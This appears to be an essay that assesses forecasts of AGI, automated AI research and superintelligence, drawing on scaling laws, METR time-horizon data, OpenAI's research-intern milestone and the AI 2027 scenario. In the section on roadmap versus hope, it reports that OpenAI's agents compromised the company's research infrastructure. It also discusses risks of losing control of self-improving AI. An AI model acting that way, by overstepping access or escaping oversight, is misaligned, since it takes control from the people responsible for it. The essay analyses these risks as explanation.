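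Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. As LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika, this lets a system rate its own attempts and learn from them, whereas most other answers need a human judge. The speed of progress in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about tasks that can be checked easily and reliably, but weaker evidence about running a business or raising a child, where mistakes can take years to show.

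### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades warning AI researchers against reading too much into success. He used the phrase "first-step fallacy", which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the linguist who doubted machine translation, for the mistake of treating an early success as proof of being on a continuous path to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to thinking that someone who climbs a hill will reach the sky if they keep going.

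In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that searched for a sequence of steps from a problem to its solution. It worked on small puzzles, but that was very little evidence that it would work on large ones, because the number of possibilities usually grows too fast to search. For example, there are 181,440 different orders in which to tour ten cities, ignoring direction and starting point, and about 60 quadrillion for twenty.

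Dreyfus was right that a first step proves nothing by itself. Some first steps do lead to the goal, as Goddard's 1926 rocket did, but in that case engineers could calculate from the rocket equation how far they still had to go. Language models have no such equation. Scaling laws relate computing power to prediction error, but nobody has a formula that relates prediction error to everything a human mind can do.

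The opposite fallacy is to treat an early failure as proof that there is no path to the goal. Dreyfus's objections to the AI of the 1960s were largely sound, since researchers never managed to write down common sense as a set of rules. His objections were much less informative about machines that learn from examples.

### Is learning to be human-like too hard?

Some critics look for a conclusive proof of what language models cannot do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle, but they argue that nobody can produce such a machine by training it on data.

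In their proof, an engineer works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance. They prove that no practical method can always do this unless practical methods also exist for a huge family of problems that theorists believe are intractable. As the situations become more complex, she soon needs more computing time than the universe could supply. They argue that the problem must be at least as hard for a real company, which lacks these ideal conditions.

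Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, replied later that year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof rules out a method that works for every possible pattern of behaviour, including those with no usable regularity. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it may be among the easier ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that it belongs among the hard cases, and allow for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

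An intractability proof is good evidence that no practical method solves every case of a problem, but people seldom need a method that does. For example, theorists believe that no practical method can always find the shortest tour of many cities. In 2006, researchers nevertheless found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that it was the shortest.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

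Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a changing environment.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one example for long enough gives the same averages as watching many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across many players, the money grows 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with one dollar has about half a cent, while a few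 enormous winners bring the average to about $131.

The usual mathematical guarantees for machine-learning systems assume that the situations a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption fails when the world changes. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, and that good results in training therefore guarantee nothing about how a system will perform in use.

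Landgrebe and Smith also give reasonable replies to two common objections. The first relies on a well-known theorem that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function over a limited range. They reply that the theorem gives no method for finding the right network, and that human behaviour is not a fixed function anyway. The second is that a computer could simulate a brain because brains obey physical laws. They reply that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles.

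The step from there to impossibility is much weaker. A model can still succeed without a guarantee of success, and people use statistical models outside their original conditions all the time, with mixed results. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond well to new situations without preparation. So at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of the brain. Like Newcomb, they have a strong case against copying one design, but to rule out AGI they would have to show that engineers cannot produce any system with the same ability, including one that works quite differently from a brain.

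Landgrebe and Smith's evidence about existing models is also mixed. They predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data, and cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as an early sign. Six weeks after the date on their essay, Alpöge and Claude announced a proof that could not have been in any model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules and so is not the kind of open environment they mean. That would make their claim easier to defend but leave fewer predictions to test. To their credit, they say plainly that flawed benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible.

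### A weakness that has lasted

Language models in general use still learn almost nothing lasting from their own experience. Training sets a model's weights, which normally don't change as people use it. If someone corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Developers work around this by letting models keep notes or read much longer inputs. A new employee also takes notes, but after six months has usually learned a good deal that the notes don't contain.

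GPT-3 could not keep learning after its training ended in 2020, and language models in late 2026 still cannot. By the reasoning above, so many generations without improvement are strong evidence that scale alone will not fix this, which is unsurprising because a larger model still has fixed weights. They are much weaker evidence about whether a different training method would work. Continuing to train a network on new material tends to make it forget old material, and a company might not want its product to change without supervision. People and many animals learn throughout their lives, so the weakness is not a limit on every physical system.

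### The five questions in late 2026

No known law prevents a language model from doing what a human mind does. Turing's result applies to any procedure, whether a person or a machine carries it out, and the arguments from intractability and ergodicity depend on assumptions that critics can reasonably reject. Brains are a natural example of general intelligence, but no brain learned mainly by predicting text, so they do not show that this method can produce it.

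Developers can name some of the abilities that AGI would still need, such as learning that lasts and reliable planning, but they don't agree on how to achieve them. LeCun says that a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing. If he is right, AGI is still a speculative technology, and further progress within the present method would not change that.

Machine-checked proofs are an excellent measure of mathematical ability because a program checks each step, and fluent writing does not affect the result. Scores on other tests follow ability less closely, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that they can be too high or too low.

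LeCun told an audience at Brown University that investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence. Spending on that scale will test the idea unusually thoroughly, even if it is wrong.

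## Automated AI research: the roadmap being followed now

If making language models larger won't enable them to learn from experience or plan reliably, someone has to invent better methods. OpenAI wants AI to do much of that work. In autumn 2025, the company set targets of September 2026 for an automated research "intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company might totally fail to meet them.

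The plan leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Some people hope this would produce a breakthrough in making AI follow human intentions, according to Fortune (2026). Many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly become too capable for people to control.

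Forecasts of when AI research might be automated mostly extrapolate three trends: how well models predict text, how much computing power developers use, and how long a task AI can complete.

### Scaling laws and computing power

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law of this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is a model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model grew, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

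Training uses computing power roughly in proportion to N times D, so a developer with ten times as much computing power can increase parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2 each. If both exponents are 0.3, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues found, each of the last two terms falls to 71 percent of its original value. Another tenfold increase takes it to 50 percent. Each 29 percent reduction therefore requires ten times as much computing power as the one before.

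The formula does not predict what a model will be able to do. L is an average over billions of tokens, most of them ordinary words, so a small fall in L could mean that the model has improved at algebra or at guessing surnames. The formula also describes training on text, whereas developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

Computing power is easier to plan. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year and could probably continue at that rate until 2030. It examined limits on electricity, chip production, training data, and the time signals take to cross a network of chips, and found that electricity and chip production were the tightest. By 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. With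 the exponents above, that would cut the avoidable part of GPT-4's error to about a quarter.

Epoch's estimate resembles a roadmap, since engineers know how to build the power stations and chip factories it requires and can count how many more are needed. It also suggests when the trend will end. Ten more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply computing power by about a million, and no company could pay for that unless computing became vastly cheaper.

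### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a series that measures work, which the previous two do not. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

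METR first times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

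A forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points make b about 0.8. If the curve holds at higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 95 percent of the time only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of half a minute. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about these shorter times than about the two-hour figure.

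Long horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for many of the long tasks are guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings.

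Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the level of METR's time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 40 hours could be 17 or 92. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that remains untested.

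Doubling the length of a task does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little improvement to gain nearly four doublings in that range. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone extending the trend from hours to weeks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, so exponential growth in the measure may not mean exponential growth in ability.

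### From seven months to 3.6

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time then shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra, who follows the subject professionally, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would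 exceed 40. A working week is 40 hours, so the result was at the optimistic end of that forecast.

The update also included tests of judgement, on which models did much worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for models of a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

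Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, because it works best on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI, the three that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models with high scores also cannot yet do office work reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

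### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had reached its first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. The definition includes no success rate, and "under human direction" could mean one instruction in the morning or a correction every hour.

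OpenAI published more evidence than companies usually do and pointed out many of the weaknesses itself. The Rundown AI adds the caveats about price and running time.

| Measure | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents by the median researcher | Over $600 a day by mid-August | Public list prices, not OpenAI's costs |
| Agents' running time | 3.1 workdays for each human workday | Counts time, not useful research |
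| Experiments per active experimenter | A record in August | Available computing power had also grown |
| Success on researchers' tasks | Mostly rose from January to July | An AI classifier did the grading |

Some of the everyday evidence is more convincing. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. People stop asking colleagues for help when they can get it elsewhere, and these researchers had no reason to stop asking just so that a milestone would be met.

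Researchers still step in often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

The company's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), gave figures for particular kinds of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

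An agent that finishes fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks alone will presumably finish even fewer of those that take days. OpenAI's claim to have an intern therefore depends heavily on its definition of an intern, which includes human direction. With that direction, the claim is believable, and the system is clearly useful. How long the system can run is poor evidence for the claim, just as inferences per second were poor evidence of whether Japan's Fifth Generation computers understood anything. The share of tasks it completes without intervention is a far better measure, and an automated researcher will need a much higher share.

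### Ramez Naam's comparison with ordinary work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted models' scores on it into METR's time horizons, in hours. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's, comparing the same models in each case.

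Naam also compares the companies' figures with that of the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons in ordinary work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

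The gap looks smaller at 50 percent success, but it is still large. If agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 percent horizon in OpenAI's research is probably between two and three hours. METR's working week is about 15 times as long. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, although people disagree about the reason.

Naam's essay lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the index may be the wrong measure to convert. This objection has some merit, because Naam's figures of 33 and 41 depend on two chained statistical fits, and an error in either would carry into the ratio. But OpenAI's 46 percent doesn't depend on the conversion, and it is also far below what a 40-hour horizon would suggest.

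Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's researchers with the best model from any company, but it cannot explain the 33-fold gap between one company's models in tests and the same models at work.

The last objection is that some tasks may be impossible, which could greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. If 19 percent of researchers' requests are impossible for anybody, perhaps because the necessary data do not exist, an agent has to complete nearly 99 percent of the rest to succeed 80 percent of the time overall. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours if every request were possible. Including the impossible requests would reduce the same agent's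 80% horizon to about 11 minutes.

So a modest share of impossible requests could produce almost all of Naam's gap. But the same imaginary agent would still complete about 72 percent of three-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI reports 46 percent for tasks of about that length. Impossible requests can exaggerate the gap at 80 percent, but they leave much of the gap at 50 percent unexplained.

Differences in how long people take to do the tasks may explain some of the remainder. Someone who has never seen a piece of software takes much longer to repair it than the person who maintains it, so the same repair could count as a long task in a test and a short one at work. Ordinary tasks also tend to be vaguer than test tasks, which must be precise enough to grade automatically. These doubts don't overturn Naam's main conclusion that a horizon measured on tidy tasks greatly overstates how long an agent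 can be left alone with real ones.

### Has AI research sped up?

A company could gain a lot from agents that need frequent help, so METR also tried to measure their effect on progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR found when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews.

Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index tracks tasks with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,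 but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR was less sure of the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. In informal polls, some staff had put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave this little weight. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR also warned that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the tests, and that Anthropic's earlier progress had been rather slow, which makes later progress look faster.

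In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump with no change of pace, so both accounts include some acceleration. The jump matters for forecasting because a company that has gained from one unusually good model cannot count on another every year.

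Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but the removal means that few people can check the best evidence for recursive self-improvement.

### AI 2027 compared with events

The best-known forecast of a runaway acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, as Kokotajlo summarised it in a debate recorded for Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), a company automates coding, which speeds up its research until it can automate the whole research process. Research then accelerates again and produces superintelligence. All of this happens inside AI companies during 2027, while the wider economy still looks much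 as it did in 2025. The economy begins to transform in 2028.

The scenario depends on AI research becoming 25 times faster once AI slightly outperforms the best human researchers. To estimate this speedup, Kokotajlo's team imagined AI researchers who think 30 times as fast as people. Experiments do not run faster, so these researchers have a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of thought. The team reduced the 30 based on what people at AI companies had said about how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down. It then combined the reduced figure with other estimates and lowered the result to be cautious.

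OpenAI's September report names a reason for doubt. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that resist automation fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work, research can go at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. For research to go 25 times as fast, AI must take over at least 96 percent of the work, including the time spent waiting for experiments. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can avoid a bottleneck by changing what they do, for instance by planning fewer and better experiments. The last few percent of the work can still greatly limit the speedup, and they may well include choosing research directions and judging results.

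Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in the same debate that most tasks are more like writing than chess. A faster thinker plays better chess, but good writing also depends on knowledge of the world, which people gain slowly by trying things out. He expected change over decades. The objection is only partly convincing for AI research, because much of what AI researchers study is inside computers. But large training runs take weeks or months, and researchers have to wait for them however fast they think.

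Early checks found AI progress behind the scenario's forecasts. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on a standard coding test by the end of that month, while the best model had scored about 75%. The scenario's steepest curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. In Naam's comparison, the gap was larger, with the scenario's horizons at 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

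By contrast, events have been fairly close to the scenario on research speed. In the scenario, AI made the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast by October, and that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then AI made them improve about 80 percent faster. The two figures measure different things, and METR's is very uncertain, but it is no evidence that the scenario was far ahead of events.

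Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, that the team's estimates had always been later than 2027, and that "around 2030" was now a fair summary. In November 2026, Naam said the group's leaders, in their latest updates, still projected a singularity, or runaway growth in AI's abilities, fairly soon.

### From a working week to a working year

Many forecasters treat a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, as a rough proxy for an AI's ability to do a researcher's job. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/40), or 5.6 doublings. If a 33-fold gap separates tests from real work, an AI needs another log₂(33), or 5.0 doublings, to reach a one-year horizon on real work.

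| Doubling time | Gap between tests and work | Months from November 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | None | 20 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | None | 40 | Early 2030 |
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 38 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months | 33-fold | 75 | Early 2033 |

At the faster rate, the factor-of-33 gap adds only about 18 months to the forecast, because exponential growth makes up large factors quickly. The combined rows are approximate, since Naam's gap is for 80 percent success and METR's 40 hours is for 50 percent.

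The same method applies to OpenAI's own deadline of March 2028, which is 16 months after METR's report. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon in tests would reach about 870 hours by then, or five months of work. Dividing by 33 gives 26 hours, or just over three working days. An agent that completed half of its three-day tasks without help would be an excellent research intern by OpenAI's definition, but few people would call it a researcher.

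A fixed gap is also a generous assumption. If the horizon in ordinary work doubled only every seven months while the horizon in tests doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would double about every seven months. Naam's data cover less than half a year, which is too short to tell whether the gap is growing like that.

The likely error in these dates grows the further ahead they are, as it does in forecasts of solar panel prices, but there are too few long tasks to estimate by how much. A misjudged starting point matters least, since even ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the faster forecasts by only four months. A change in the doubling time matters far more. AI that speeds up research could shorten it, and slower growth in computing power could lengthen it. The date in the last row of the table falls after 2030, when Epoch expects the current growth in computing power to become very hard to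 sustain, so it could easily be too early.

### What is roadmap and what is hope

The most serious missing step is a safe method for reaching full recursive self-improvement with systems that still do what people intend. OpenAI admits in its September report that it does not have one yet. The company hopes automated researchers will help develop one, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

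The problem has already affected the schedule. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that training runs relied on, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by shifting work to other models, so the restrictions did little to reduce the company's training overall.

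Judgement is the other large gap. OpenAI says that people still choose the priorities, and METR found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently at Anthropic. There is no agreed way to measure good research judgement and no quick way to train it, since it can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one. Models may learn it as a side effect of other training, as they learned facts about moving tables. The improvement in evaluation design over the past year is weak evidence that they are doing so.

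| Part of the plan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More computing power, to about 2030 | Roadmap, with known methods and measured limits |
| Writing code, running and monitoring experiments | Close to a roadmap, with success rates for each kind of task |
| Days of research without human help | Trend extrapolation from tidier tasks |
| Choosing directions and judging ideas | Hope, with early signs of improvement |
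| Keeping self-improving AI under control | Missing step, by OpenAI's own account |

The date for the intern therefore deserves more trust than the date for the automated researcher. OpenAI could plan for the intern because agents in 2025 already did shorter versions of the same work. The automated researcher also depends on the last two rows, and for those the March 2028 date is a target without a plan that outsiders can inspect. A chip roadmap would have marked both rows in red, meaning that no solution was known. Chipmakers solved most of their red cells, but they had several methods to choose from, whereas nobody has yet shown one for making self-improvement safe.

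### The five questions for automated research

No known law of physics prevents a machine from doing AI research, and human researchers are physical systems that already do it. They are a closer precedent than birds were for aeroplanes, because the job consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code. But their example does not show that research can accelerate 25-fold, since no group of people has ever achieved that.

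OpenAI has named many of the steps towards automated AI research, including the six phases of research work in a classification it borrowed from Epoch: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents have made the most progress in the middle phases and do the least in deciding what to work on.

METR's time horizon is a good measure of success on well-defined tasks, but it is a poor measure of how long an agent can work alone in a real laboratory. With little effort, companies could publish a better measure by reporting the share of tasks of each length that agents finish without intervention each month, with people grading a sample. A year or two of these figures from several companies would improve forecasts more than another extrapolation of the horizon.

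Automated AI research is very well funded. At list prices, the agents used by the median OpenAI researcher would cost about $150,000 over a working year, comparable to a salary. This funding pays for real experiments, so automated research will get the thorough trial that molecular assemblers never had. The funding also gives companies a reason to continue before anyone has found the missing safety step. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, but the company itself decides when that is.

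## Superintelligence and the comparison with teleportation

AI companies want to automate research partly because it might produce superintelligence. Some people think superintelligence is as speculative as teleportation and warp drives, and that nobody needs to plan for it. Physicists already do a version of teleportation in the laboratory, and knowing how far they have got helps in judging the comparison.

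### What physicists teleport

In 1993 the physicist Charles Bennett and five colleagues worked out how to transfer the exact quantum state of one particle to another particle far away. They called this teleportation, but it moves no matter. The receiver has to supply the second particle, which ends up in the state the sender's particle was in.

The simplest example is a particle with two basic states, 0 and 1. It can also be in a combination of the two, with a weight of α on 0 and β on 1. If the sender measures the particle, she gets only a 0 or a 1 and loses the combination, so she can't read off α and β and send them by phone.

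The method therefore needs two more particles that are entangled, which means that their joint state cannot be described one particle at a time. The sender has one and the receiver has the other. The sender measures her original particle together with her entangled one, which reveals how the two are related but nothing about α or β. The four possible results are equally likely, and each leaves the receiver's particle in a different state.

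| Sender's result | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Receiver's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | α | β | None |
| B | α | −β | Reverse the sign on 1 |
| C | β | α | Swap 0 and 1 |
| D | −β | α | Swap 0 and 1, then reverse the sign on 1 |

The sender reports her result in an ordinary two-bit message, which the receiver uses to make the correction. Until the message arrives, the receiver's particle gives random results, so the method can't send information faster than light. The sender's measurement also destroys the original state. Better equipment would not change this, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

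In 2017 Chinese physicists teleported the states of single photons from Tibet to a satellite up to 1,400 kilometres away. They recorded 911 successes in 32 days. The received states matched the originals with an average score of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.67 is the best possible without entanglement. In 2025 a team at Oxford used teleportation to carry out a logic operation between two small quantum computers two metres apart, a technique that could help engineers build larger ones. Nobody has teleported the complete state of anything as big as a bacterium.

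### From a photon to a person

A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If 100 bits are enough to describe each atom's type and position, a full description takes 7 × 10²⁹ bits. Researchers have sent 10¹⁵ bits a second down a single experimental fibre. At that rate, the transmission would take

7 × 10²⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 7 × 10¹⁴ seconds

or about 22 million years.

Like Campbell's calculation about Moon rockets, this one assumes a particular way of doing the job, so it does not prove that teleporting a person is impossible. A billion fibres would transmit the data in about eight days. Much of the body is water, and a sensible engineer would not record the position of every water molecule.

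Scanning and rebuilding the body are the more serious obstacles. Nobody knows how to record the position of every atom in a body, or how to put that many atoms in place before the tissue decays. Rebuilding would require something like a molecular assembler, but the best experiments of 2026 attach carbon atoms to silicon only two at a time. Teleporting the full quantum state would be harder still, because it would need a vast supply of entangled particles protected from every disturbance.

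Teleporting a person may not require sending their full quantum state, because that state changes constantly in a warm body and people survive the changes. If so, a machine could send an ordinary description of the person instead. But nothing in physics would force such a machine to destroy the original, so it would copy the traveller rather than move them.

In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), the physicist Michio Kaku sorted the technologies of science fiction into three classes. Class I, which includes teleportation, covers technologies that break no known law of physics and might exist in some form within a century or two. Class II covers those at the edge of what physicists understand, such as faster-than-light travel. Class III covers those that break known laws, such as perpetual motion machines. Kaku also put thinking robots in Class I, so by his ranking, anyone who compares superintelligence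 to teleportation concedes that it may be physically possible. His dates are less reliable than his classes, because a technology that breaks no known law may still never be built.

### What critics have compared AI with

The best-known published comparisons use examples other than teleportation. In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, but did not call it impossible. His evidence was that translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated much worse.

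Ng repeated the line for years, for slightly different purposes. At a conference covered by Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to committees that studied the risk but didn't want to sit on one. A year later he told Stanford GSB (2017) that talk of evil AI was distracting from job losses.

Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, so its settlers would have generations to respond. People disagree about whether superintelligence would come with as much warning. Stuart Russell, who also uses the story of the nuclear chain reaction, replied that AI research is more like a plan to move everyone to Mars with no thought for what they will breathe. His version assumes that the journey has begun, which was doubtful in 2015, but several large companies have since made AGI their stated goal.

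The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in the *Guardian* in August 2014 that the gulf between existing computers and human-level AI was as wide as the one between existing space flight and practical faster-than-light travel. (People sometimes credit a warp-drive comparison to another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, but his two best-known essays on the subject use other examples.) Winfield's comparison makes human-level AI sound less plausible than it is, because human-level intelligence already exists in humans, whereas known proposals for a warp drive generally need a kind of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in quantity.

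Yann LeCun compares AI safety with the safety of jet engines. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and decades of refinement. The magazine's editors added that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. In 2023 he told the BBC that worrying about superhuman AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. A forum post, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, quotes a version of this comparison set in 1920.

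The ten years between those versions matter because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on his turbojet in January 1930. An engineer with his drawings could have asked what would happen if a turbine blade broke, but in 1920 there were no such drawings. LeCun is right that people can't make a machine safe without some idea of its design, but they can sometimes start before it runs. Fermi's team fitted the first nuclear reactor with control rods before starting it, because they understood how the reaction could run away. Refinement by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors, and LeCun has no doubt that they will. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says that they have left some teenagers depressed.

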